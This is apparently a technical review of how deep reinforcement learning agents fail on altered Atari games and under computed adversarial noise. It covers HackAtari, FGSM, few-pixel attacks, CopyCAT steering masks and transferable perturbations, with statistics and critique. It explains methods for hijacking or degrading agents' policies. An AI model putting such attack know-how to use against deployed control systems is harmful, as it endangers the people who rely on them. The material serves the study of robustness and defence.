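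An average can also conceal a few disastrous games. Li and colleagues therefore certify a measure that penalises variation. For a return $X$ and a negative number $\beta$,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\approx \mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

so of two agents with the same average, the steadier one gets the higher value. They tested the method on Lunar Lander, on CartPole, and on a problem about when to replace a machine, which all have far smaller inputs than an Atari screen.

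### Putting different games on one scale

Atari scores have no common unit. The DQN agent that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 123 in Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and 14,030 in River Raid, a shooting game. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score,

$$\text{HNS}=\frac{A-R}{|H-R|}$$

where $A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ the score of random play and $H$ that of a human expert. Random play gets 0 and the expert gets 1. In Breakout, the reference scores are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for professional game testers, so the DQN agent gets 121.3 / 28.8 = 4.2. The professionals played only the original games. A normalised score on an altered game therefore compares the agent with an expert who was playing something slightly different.

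Agents' scores also vary widely from one game to the next. If eight games of Breakout end with 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 250 points, the mean is 34.6, which is far from every score. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, here 3, 4, 4 and 5, which gives 4.

Blüml and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval with each IQM. They calculate it by bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded results, recalculates the IQM for each sample, and keeps the range that contains the middle 95% of these IQMs. Bootstrapping needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it cannot make up for a small number of training runs, because three runs provide little evidence of how a fourth would turn out.

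When results come from different games, the extremes that trimming removes may be the interesting part. Blüml and colleagues average each agent's normalised scores over the variations of a game, then take the IQM over all the games. By this measure, IMPALA stayed above expert level on the altered games, yet it scored zero on the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Those are four of the 17 games, so most or all of them fall into the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards.

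### Performance change

The measure that Blüml and colleagues use to compare agents with people is the performance change,

$$\text{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score of random play on the same version of the game. Zero means no change, +100% means that the player's lead over random play doubled, and −100% means that it vanished.

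Subtracting the random-play score matters when the alteration changes how many points the game awards. In Asterix, a game about collecting objects, one variation turns the player into Obelix and raises the random-play score from 219 to 2,063. DQN's score fell from 10,212 to 3,812, a loss of 63% before the subtraction and 82% after it.

One variation of Breakout draws the paddle and the ball in a different red. The DQN agent fell from 123 points to 4, while random play scored 1.31 on the original and 1.00 on the altered version. Its performance change is

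$$\frac{(4-1.00)-(123-1.31)}{123-1.31}=\frac{3.00-121.69}{121.69}\approx-98\%$$

The human volunteers went from 8.35 points to 10.31, which gives (9.31 − 7.04) / 7.04, or about +32%.

The agent's score clearly collapsed, with 95% intervals of 85 to 178 points before the change and 2 to 6 after. Since the network receives only grey values, the cause must be the brightness of the paddle and ball rather than their hue. The same agent still scored 144 points when every brick turned red.

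However, the percentages make the human results look more informative than they are. The volunteers were beginners who were still learning, and they scored about a quarter of what an expert does on the normalised scale. The agent started with about 15 times their score and had 122 points above random play to lose, while they had about seven. The volunteers' intervals, 3 to 14 and 4 to 19, overlap heavily, so the data don't establish that they improved.

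IMPALA's score fell from 303 points to 76 on the recoloured version, a loss of 75%, but it still scored seven times as much as the volunteers. Performance change measures how well a player keeps an existing level of skill. It does not show which player is better at the altered game.

### The HackAtari study

Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that play from pixels: DQN, PPO, IMPALA, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN. C51 predicts the whole spread of possible returns instead of the average, i-DQN learns from several successive Bellman updates together, and M-DQN adds a term to the reward that steadies training. They trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others, though C51 was available for only 12 games. They also tested agents that receive objects instead of plain pixels, and these mostly kept their scores when only colours changed.

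HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of 33 games. The study used 17 games and 32 variations, one to four per game. Each agent played 30 episodes in each setting, ten for each of three random seeds.

For the human comparison, the researchers chose 15 of the games and one variation of each. They recruited adults aged 18 to 73 through the online platform Prolific and paid them £7 plus up to £3 depending on their scores. Each person played only one game, with practice and a test on the original version before the altered one. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people finished the study, and 128 remained after the researchers removed those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text also gives 128 but mentions 134 at one point without explaining the difference. With either total, there were only eight or nine people per game.

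People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten, and Blüml and colleagues report that the other deep agents lost more. Applying their formula to the published scores gives these changes for some of the games:

| Game and alteration | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | −98% | −75% | +32% |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | −100% | −100% | +429% |
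| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | −96% | −104% | +479% |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | −102% | +4% | +99% |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | −14% | +3% | +30% |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | −82% | +7,064% | +1,509% |
| Bank Heist, two banks replaced by police cars | −100% | −100% | −5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | −90% | −87% | −37% |

By the same calculation, DQN lost more than half its score in 14 of the 15 games, all except Star Gunner. The losses are so large that any reasonable statistic would show them.

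The count of ten for IMPALA is less reliable than it looks because it includes Bowling, where the agent's raw score rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a 57% loss because the score for random play rose more, from 63 to 90. The baseline of 63 is odd, since it is higher than the original scores of five of the six agents and the earlier reference data give random play only 23 points. Without Bowling, IMPALA lost more than half its score in nine of 14 games.

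Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 variations selectively, picking ones on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to play as well as before or better. The results therefore show that such alterations exist for many games, but not how often an arbitrary alteration would severely reduce an agent's performance, and many of the variations they left out did little harm.

The human players also had help. They always played the altered version last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, so part of their improvement may come from ordinary practice. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much. On the sample instruction page for Freeway, players could also read that all the cars had stopped.

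### Was the altered game harder?

A lower score on an altered game may only mean that the game became harder. Earlier tests often made games harder, which lowers people's scores too. Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem by making the games easier. Crossing a road full of parked cars takes no more skill than crossing a busy one, so added difficulty can't explain why an agent that could cross the busy road now fails.

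This argument is convincing where the alteration clearly removes a danger, as in Freeway. It is weaker where the researchers need human scores to show that the game became easier. They define a simplification as a change that leaves people scoring at least as well as before, and two of their 15 variations do not meet this definition.

In Bank Heist, the player robs banks while being chased by police. The variation is not a simplification, because it makes the game harder by replacing two banks with police cars, though it also makes each robbery worth more. People's scores fell by only about 5%, within wide margins of error, while every pixel-based agent scored exactly zero.

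In Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell 37% when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, since most had already scored slightly lower on the first test than in practice, or that they may have learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. The second explanation would make the human failure similar to the agents', though smaller. In an earlier study, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), people's scores rose from 4,592 to 6,149 on a changed maze. But that study had as few as three players per game, and the spread was nearly as large as the scores.

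The earlier study used a better control that doesn't depend on people: it trained a new agent on the changed game. A PPO agent trained on the normal maze scored 2,312 there and 456 on the changed maze. An agent trained on the changed maze scored 2,228 on it. The changed maze was therefore about as easy to learn as the normal one, so the first agent's loss came from the change rather than from extra difficulty.

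In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey. Removing the enemies raised people's scores from 2,344 to 12,200. The PPO agent trained on the normal game scored zero without enemies, and so did the one trained without them. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never learned to climb to the joey because they never received the reward for it in training. Punching monkeys also earns points in the normal game, but the alteration removes the monkeys. A change that makes a game easier for people can therefore make it harder for an algorithm that learns only from points. A 100% loss in Kangaroo may reflect missing rewards as much as a failure to adapt.

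## Computed noise added to the screen

Random noise too faint to see hardly affects a trained agent, because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the network mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows how the network responds to each pixel can choose whether to brighten or darken it so that the effects add up.

### How tiny changes add up

Take a linear function, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results: $g(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker may change every input by at most ε and wants to raise the output as far as possible. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, so the perturbation is $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The output then rises by

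$$g(x+\eta)-g(x)=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

None of the terms is negative, so the total grows with the number of inputs. An Atari observation has 28,224 inputs, so with ε = 0.001 the output rises by 28.2 times the average size of a weight.

Suppose $g$ is a DQN's value for "down" minus its value for "up", and the weights average 0.01 in size. The attack then changes $g$ by 0.28. That is 14 times the change needed to reverse a choice between actions valued at 0.62 and 0.60, but too small to reverse one between actions valued at 0.62 and 0.10.

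If the attacker tossed a coin for each sign instead, the typical change would be $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With weights of equal size this comes to 0.0017, which is 168 times less than 0.28 and too little to reverse even the close decision. The factor of 168 is the square root of 28,224, so the advantage of computed noise over random noise can grow as pictures get larger. (When the weights differ in size, the advantage is smaller.)

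A neural network is not linear, but Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often behave like linear functions over surprisingly large regions of the input. Within such a region, the gradient takes the place of $w$. It lists how fast an output changes as each input value changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced for image classifiers:

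$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the picture and $y$ for the correct label. $J$ is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

### Applying the method to a policy

Game frames are not labeled with the correct action, so Huang and colleagues assume that a trained agent plays well and treat its preferred action $a^*$ as correct. The loss is $-\log p(a^*)$, where $p(a^*)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The noise makes the preferred action less probable.

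This works directly for A3C and TRPO, whose networks output probabilities. A DQN has no probabilities to work with. If the attacker counts its chosen action as having probability 1, the gradient is zero for almost every picture, because a very small change in the input usually leaves the same action on top. The attacker therefore gets no hint about which way to push. Huang and colleagues solve this by passing the action values through a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

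$$p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

Values of 0.62 and 0.60 become probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, which change smoothly with the input. Working out the gradient of the loss gives

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_{b\neq a^*}p(b)\,\big(\nabla_x Q(b)-\nabla_x Q(a^*)\big)$$

so the noise raises the values of the other actions relative to the preferred one. The softmax is only for computing the noise. During play, the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

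The method pushes the agent away from the action it ranks highest, but the action it takes instead may be no worse. Pong, for example, allows six joystick actions. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked them by hand and found only three different effects: up, down and no movement. An attack that replaces an action with its duplicate therefore doesn't change how the paddle moves.

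### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C, using the 2013 network design for all three, and started five training runs for each combination of game and algorithm. They kept up to three of the runs that came within 80% of the best score. Each result is an average over ten games.

The attacks lowered the scores of agents from all three algorithms in all four games. In many cases, invisible ℓ∞ noise with a limit of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most susceptible, especially to ℓ∞ noise in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. However, the ranking of the algorithms is based on few agents, since some combinations, such as A3C in Seaquest, had only one agent good enough to test.

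At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage. The way the budgets are set partly explains this. For a linear function and the budgets that Huang and colleagues used, the largest possible changes in output under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon d\,\max_i|w_i|$$

The ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on the most influential pixels. In Pong, changing the pixels with the largest gradients produced the fake ball, a bright spot below the real one, though nobody programmed the attack to draw a ball. The agent's mistake is easy to understand because it moved toward something that looked like a ball, but mistakes caused by faint noise spread over the whole picture have no such explanation.

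Kos and Song, working at the same time, compared computed noise with random noise. They used one game, Pong, and one algorithm, A3C, with frames of only 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced it. Computed noise reduced the score at much lower levels; they tested it at 0.001 and 0.005. Their random noise was never negative, so it also slightly brightened the whole picture, which makes the comparison a little less clean than if the noise had random signs.

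They also mapped the agent's decisions around a single frame. One axis followed the computed noise, the other followed a random direction, and colour marked the agent's action at each point. Small patches of different actions sat close together, and merging duplicate actions did not make the maps smooth.

### Attacking an unseen network

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the target network's weights and so compute its gradient. To test a black-box attack, in which the attacker can't read the weights, Huang and colleagues computed the noise on one network and added it to the input of another.

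In the easier version, the attacker knew the training algorithm and the network's design but not the random numbers that training started from. In the harder version, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. Noise computed on the target itself lowered scores the most, followed by noise computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm, then noise computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm. Even this last kind cut scores significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε. With the ℓ1 attack, it was nearly as harmful as noise computed on the target in most combinations.

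This result was uncertain beforehand. Two image classifiers may learn from the same photographs, but a game-playing agent chooses much of its training data through its actions, so two training runs could have produced networks that relied on quite different features of the screen.

### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues added noise to every frame. At most moments in a game, a wrong move does little harm, so an attacker who picks the right moments can succeed by altering fewer frames.

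Kos and Song first tried adding noise on every tenth frame, which was not very effective. They then computed new noise on every tenth frame but kept adding it to the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing new noise for every frame, so noise computed for one frame still works on the next few.

They then used the agent's own estimate of its future reward, adding noise only when the estimate was above 1.4, meaning that the agent was close to winning a point. This took about 120 injections per game, against 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and did far more damage. (The text gives ε as 0.001 for these runs, while the titles of the plots give 0.005.)

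Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much the choice of action matters at each moment:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

In Pong, $c$ is small while the ball is far away and large just before it arrives. Lin and colleagues attacked only when $c$ exceeded a threshold. Instead of FGSM, they used a slower method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a small perturbation leading to a chosen output. They chose the action the agent ranked lowest, and stopped the search when the largest change to any pixel fell below 0.007, or just under two grey levels.

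In five games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Chopper Command and Q\*bert), attacking 25% of the time steps lowered the score as much, on average, as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games. The exception was Pong, although Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially susceptible in that game. Which algorithm is more vulnerable in a particular game seems to depend on the attack or on the individual agents.

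Lin and colleagues suggest that better players may be more robust, since A3C usually scores higher than DQN. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports a counterexample in Space Invaders. Agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored higher than DQN agents before the attack, but their scores fell faster during it.

### Changing a few pixels

Qu and colleagues studied how little an attacker needs to fool a game-playing network. Their attacker can show the network images and see the probability it gives each action, but cannot read its weights. The attacker changes between one and ten pixels per frame.

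Because it has no gradient to follow, the attack searches with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with ten random proposals, each consisting of pixel positions and new brightness values. It scores each proposal by the probability of the best alternative action minus that of the original action. It then keeps the best proposals, combines and mutates them, and scores the results. The search stops when a score is positive, which means the agent's choice has changed, or after 400 trials without success.

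They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and a related method called ACKTR on six games, attacking only frames on which the agent was more certain than average. In most of the games, changing four pixels was enough to defeat the agents almost completely. In Q\*bert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's score from 10,000 points to zero. In Breakout, changing one pixel cut the scores of all four agents by more than half.

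The attack that made the fewest changes altered one pixel in more strictly selected frames. It cut a DQN agent's Breakout score from 224 points to 13.7 by altering an average of six frames out of 535. Breakout suits such an attack because a player loses one of five lives with each missed ball, so a few well-timed errors end the game.

The changes made in Qu and colleagues' attacks are probably visible to people, although they call the attacks "practically imperceptible". They report no test with people. Each pixel may change by up to 255 grey levels, and a pixel of the shrunken observation covers about two by two and a half pixels of the original screen. A bright dot of that size on a dark background could easily resemble a ball, so the attack is more like the fake ball than faint noise. The experiment does show how few pixels can decide an action.

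They also found that the pixel that worked on one frame sometimes worked on the next without a new search, much as Kos and Song's noise kept working for ten frames.

### Steering the agent

Lin and colleagues tried to lead agents to a chosen position in the game rather than just make them lose. They trained a separate network to predict future frames from a sequence of joystick actions. A planner drew 2,000 random sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted final frames were closest to a picture of the chosen position, and drew new sequences similar to those. The attacker then computed noise to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, and planned again after every step.

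For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the prediction network was less accurate. The targets were positions that random play had reached from the same starting point, so the success rates apply to ordinary positions, not especially dangerous ones.

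Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, used noise to give Pong agents a new aim, which was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen whether or not this won the point. A second network received each observation and produced the noise added to it before it reached the agent. They trained this network by reinforcement learning on the new aim while keeping the agent's weights fixed. Without the attack, eight DQN agents hit the target area around 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they did as well as agents trained for the new aim from scratch.

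Tretschk and colleagues' noise budget of ε = 0.0001 is larger than it looks, because they multiply ε by the number of inputs (28,224) to get an ℓ2 limit of 2.82. Under the convention of Huang and colleagues, the same limit corresponds to ε = 0.017, or an average change of about four grey levels. Tretschk and colleagues say the noise is visible but would not interfere with a human player, though they did not test this.

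In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) used a small set of fixed noise patterns to take control of an agent. They collected 10,000 frames of a DQN agent's play and computed one pattern, or mask, for each joystick action, designed to make the agent take that action whatever is on the screen. During play, a second agent, the controller, observes the game and picks an action, and the program adds the matching mask to the newest frame.

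The controller in Space Invaders, H.E.R.O. and Air Raid was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that scores higher than DQN in these games. A successful attack therefore raises the attacked agent's score, which provides a simple check of whether its overall play has changed. The masks redirected more than 99% of the agent's actions, and its score reached Rainbow's.

Making an agent play badly is much easier than directing its play. Redirecting most of its actions was not enough to match Rainbow's score. In one setting, the masks succeeded 85% of the time, but the score never reached Rainbow's. Targeted FGSM on the newest frame redirected at most about 75% of actions in Space Invaders and also fell short of Rainbow's score in all three games.

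The masks could also make an untrained DQN, whose weights were still random, follow Rainbow's moves, and FGSM did so at least as well. All the skill in its play came from Rainbow. This result is harder to explain as a fault in something the network had learned, because it shows that susceptibility to computed noise is present before training begins. However, Hussenot and colleagues found that trained networks resisted the noise better.

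### Directions shared between games

If one mask works on every frame, the network must have some directions in which it is sensitive nearly everywhere. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, shows why a linear policy would have them. Suppose each action $a$ has a list of weights $w_a$, and the agent takes the action with the largest $w_a\cdot s$. If the attacker adds $\varepsilon w_b$ to the picture $s$, the score of action $b$ becomes

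$$w_b\cdot(s+\varepsilon w_b)=w_b\cdot s+\varepsilon\|w_b\|^2$$

The increase is the same for every picture. As long as the weight lists of different actions do not overlap too much, the other actions gain less. Once ε is large enough to close the gap between $b$ and the action the agent would otherwise choose, the agent chooses $b$. If $b$ is a bad choice in many situations, the agent's score will fall.

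Korkmaz looked for such directions in deep networks by computing a perturbation from a single randomly chosen frame of one game and adding it to every frame of another. The agents were trained with a variant of DQN on six Atari games. The impact score is 0 when performance doesn't drop and 1 when the agent does as badly as one that always picks the worst action. Korkmaz gave all the perturbations for a game the same ℓ2 size, chosen so that random (Gaussian) noise of that size did little harm.

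| Game | One direction, from the same game | One direction, from another game | From another game, second method | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Road Runner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Bank Heist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| James Bond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

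The first two columns of results come from a method that favours perturbations concentrated on fewer pixels. In all six games, a direction this method found in a different game was harmful. The second method, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation under ℓ2. Its directions from other games did no more damage than random noise when added to Crazy Climber, Bank Heist or Time Pilot. Harmful directions shared between games therefore exist, but whether an attacker finds them depends on the method.

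In James Bond, one fixed direction did much more damage (0.61) than a new one computed for every frame (0.10). The new directions made the agent choose a different wrong action each time, while the fixed one kept pushing it toward the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Similarly, in Crazy Climber, 71% of the redirected choices went to a single action, and the agent got stuck.

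Korkmaz also computed directions from ordinary agents and tested them on agents trained to resist computed noise. A direction from a Crazy Climber agent scored 54.6% on the impact scale against the resistant Road Runner agent and 65.9% against the resistant Pong agent, while random noise scored about 2% against each. An attacker can therefore find a damaging direction without reading the target's weights, querying it or training on the same game. Korkmaz concludes that the games contain fragile cues that different networks learn to use, which is one of several competing explanations for why such noise exists.

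### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The diffusion-guided attacks by Sun and colleagues, SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, also use the network's gradient. Each time the diffusion model removes noise from a false frame, the attack shifts the frame slightly in the direction that lowers the value of the action the agent would take in response. The agent's own network estimates this value for the true game state.

Against an undefended DQN agent, attacks at every step had these results, averaged over ten runs:

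| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| Doom, a first-person shooter | 75.4 | −354 | −318 |
| AirSim, a driving simulator | 40.3 | 9.8 | 6.2 |

When SHIFT-O altered only a quarter of the frames, the agent still scored 55 in Doom but lost Pong by almost the maximum, with a score of −20.8. At the quarter setting, SHIFT-I instead shows the agent invented frames throughout and steers them toward bad decisions only a quarter of the time.

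A person who saw some of these frames, such as the one with the missing pedestrian, would also act wrongly. The high losses show that an agent depends on what its screen depicts, as any player does. They are weaker evidence than the 2017 results that agents are sensitive to changes that leave the depicted scene the same.

Schott and colleagues, in their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks, deliberately limit the damage so that an agent can learn from being attacked. Let $Q$ be the value of an action with no attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ its value under the worst attack allowed, in both cases for the best possible play. An attack is α-reward-preserving if the value under it, $Q_\xi$, satisfies

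$$Q_\xi\ge Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

For example, if an action is worth 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, an attack with α = 0.3 must leave it worth at least 4.4. A second network estimates how strong the attack can be in each situation. The paper illustrates the idea on a small grid, with the attack on the rules of movement instead of the picture. A planner that prepared for the worst case never went to the goal there, but it did with α = 0.3.

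The recent ARB4WM tests used simulated robots instead of games. Computed noise again did far more damage than random noise, this time to Dreamer agents and their learned world models, so the weakness is probably not limited to old games or to DQN.

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) extends the tests to behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to control a robot by copying demonstrations, without rewards. The attacks used universal perturbations, each a single pattern added to every picture. On a task called Can, a policy based on a diffusion model succeeded 99% of the time under random noise and never under a pattern computed for it. The same pattern cut the success rate of a plain behaviour-cloning policy from 72% to 1%. On an easier task called Lift, the diffusion policy still succeeded 97% of the time under the pattern computed for it, because that task leaves more room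 for wrong movements.

### Does the attacker need access to the input?

All the attacks above change the numbers that reach the network. One objection is that an attacker who can do this could just as well replace the whole picture or change the agent's actions directly. The objection is strongest for noise too faint to survive rounding, because the attacker has to insert it inside the program.

Hussenot and colleagues reply that reading an agent's weights is different from writing to its memory. Huang and colleagues' attack requires writing to memory because it computes noise for all four stacked frames at every step, so each frame receives new noise four times, including after the agent has stored it. In *CopyCAT*, the attacker reads the weights to prepare the masks but alters only the newest frame, before the agent stores it.

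This restriction does little to hinder the attacker. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin attacked DQN and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders in the same way, with a new perturbation for each incoming frame. An ε of at most 0.1 grey levels cut scores by more than half, and an ε of at most 0.2 reduced them to the level of random play. Changes that small would still be lost in rounding. They also computed a single fixed pattern from one episode and added it to every frame. The fixed pattern needed an average change (under ℓ2) of about one grey level for Rainbow and two for DQN, so at least part of it could survive rounding in an 8-bit picture.

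Speed has been a smaller obstacle for attackers than access. *CopyCAT* presents its masks partly as a way to avoid computing new noise at every step. But *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) measured the time on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, where the attacker had 7.9 milliseconds per step. FGSM took 0.3 milliseconds, and a precomputed universal pattern took 0.03. Only a slower method, which took 20 milliseconds, exceeded the limit.

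Attacks that transfer between networks, such as those of Huang and colleagues and Korkmaz, don't require the attacker to read the weights. Neither does the search by Qu and colleagues, but their attacker must be able to query the network and see its action probabilities. In all of these attacks, the attacker must still alter the input. Tretschk and colleagues list that ability among their assumptions and suggest that an attacker could hack a sensor or change the physical surroundings. Huang and colleagues mention paint on a road, and Qu and colleagues mention a sticker on a stop sign. These suggestions are based on work with image classifiers, and all three groups ran their own experiments entirely on computers.

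Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes the objection about access more seriously and looks for attacks that an adversary could carry out in the world. Korkmaz describes the adversary in the related research paper as another player who can only make ordinary moves in a simulated environment. The agent under attack receives a true picture of an opponent behaving strangely. This answers the objection, but it tests something different, because the agent may lose to an unfamiliar opponent without being sensitive to small pixel changes.

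The objection does make invisible noise an unlikely way to sabotage a game-playing agent, but it doesn't affect whether the network is sensitive. Korkmaz says the purpose of computing these directions is to learn what agents have picked up from their training environments, and a researcher can do that on a computer where they can change every number.

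## Objects or screens shifted by a few pixels

Moving a paddle up a few pixels in the game itself requires no access to the network and no search for the most damaging change. If the network then fails, that failure is harder to dismiss than one caused by noise computed to mislead it.

### The raised paddle in Breakout

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, wrote their own version of Breakout and trained A3C agents on its standard layout for 200,000 frames. They then moved the paddle up "by a few pixels" (they give no exact number) and tested the agents without further training. The agents averaged 0.60 points per game, losing about as many points for missed balls as they won. Scores varied widely (standard deviation 20.05), even though the average covers only the best two of five training runs.

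The drop in the agents' scores is harder to measure because the paper lists no A3C score for the standard layout. Vicarious, the company where the researchers worked, reported in its article *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) that the agent had achieved expert scores on that layout, but gave no number.

The researchers' own system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.42 points with the raised paddle and 36.33 on the standard layout. Instead of a policy, it learns rules of cause and effect, which might include that the paddle moves left when the player presses "left" and the space beside it is empty. It chooses its moves by finding a reward that the rules make possible and working backwards to the actions that lead to it. Each rule concerns an object and its close neighbours and applies anywhere on the screen, so a rule learned from a low paddle also applies to a raised one.

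The Schema Network also had an advantage because it receives object data instead of a picture. Kansky and colleagues assume that a separate vision system has already found and tracked the objects. The network is given a list of every object pixel, each labeled with the part of the brick, paddle, wall or ball it belongs to. It always receives the paddle's correct position, so raising the paddle is unlikely to disrupt its play.

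To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave some A3C agents similar object information in 34 extra image layers. Four layers marked which shape each pixel belonged to, and 30 marked individual pixels of the paddle. These agents averaged 11.10 points with the raised paddle. Going by the averages, the object information closed about a quarter of the gap between A3C and the Schema Network, but even that is uncertain because the standard deviation was 17.44. Vicarious calls the improvement minor.

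The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two systems use the information. The extra layers give A3C the paddle's position, but the paddle never changed height in training, so A3C couldn't learn that the same play works at another height. The Schema Network's rules ignore absolute position by design. The experiment is good evidence that such rules still work after the shift, but it doesn't show that any system can discover them from pixels.

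Vicarious also tested its own version of Space Invaders with the shields 3% higher. A3C's score fell from 44.2 points out of 50 to 34.5, and the Schema Network's from 46.5 to 45.4. Random play scored about −9 in both versions, so A3C lost roughly 17% of its lead over random play. This drop is much milder than the failure in Breakout, perhaps because a player can shoot aliens without paying much attention to the shields but can't score in Breakout without the paddle.

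### Shifted shields in Space Invaders

Blüml and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the original Atari game. They used HackAtari to move the shields right by one or three pixels, and also published scores for the unaltered game. The table gives interquartile means, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Player | Original | One pixel | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 (2,305–7,020) | 1,314 (949–2,302) | 475 (322–684) |
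| Munchausen DQN (M-DQN) | 6,183 (3,195–10,738) | 2,863 (1,983–6,178) | 820 (578–1,344) |
| i-DQN | 3,225 (2,222–4,798) | 3,853 (2,041–6,291) | 1,037 (864–1,454) |
| PPO | 1,406 (1,179–1,668) | 1,533 (1,320–1,725) | 1,158 (919–1,385) |
| IMPALA | 11,514 (5,439–19,878) | 10,415 (6,222–15,419) | 8,252 (4,306–13,849) |
| Volunteers | 238 (148–338) | not tested | 287 (175–436) |
| Random play | 138 (115–169) | 118 (92–148) | 126 (96–160) |

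After a one-pixel shift, PPO and i-DQN scored slightly higher and IMPALA slightly lower, all well within the intervals. DQN lost 70% of its lead over random play, and its intervals before and after the shift narrowly miss overlapping (2,302 against 2,305). M-DQN lost 55% of its lead, but its intervals overlap so widely that chance could explain the difference.

A three-pixel shift clearly hurt all three agents in the DQN family. DQN lost 91% of its lead over random play, M-DQN 89% and i-DQN about 70%. PPO lost 19% and IMPALA 29%, again with overlapping intervals. The game can't have become much harder, since IMPALA still scored over 8,000 points and random play scored about the same as before.

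The paper does not establish why PPO and IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's V-trace correction, its many parallel actors and its smoother updates may help it on altered games in general. Network design could also explain the difference, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of PPO's network. According to the main text, every agent except IMPALA used the standard Atari network, but according to the appendix, PPO used a network like IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the two most resistant agents shared a design, which would point to the network as the cause. If the main text is right, PPO had the same design as the fragile DQN, so something else must explain PPO's resistance.

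The volunteers' average score rose from 238 to 287 on the three-pixel version. They scored only about 100 points above random play before the shift, and the intervals are wide, so the data do not establish an improvement and are consistent with a modest loss. The data show no sign of a collapse like DQN's. Every agent still had a higher average than the volunteers after the shift.

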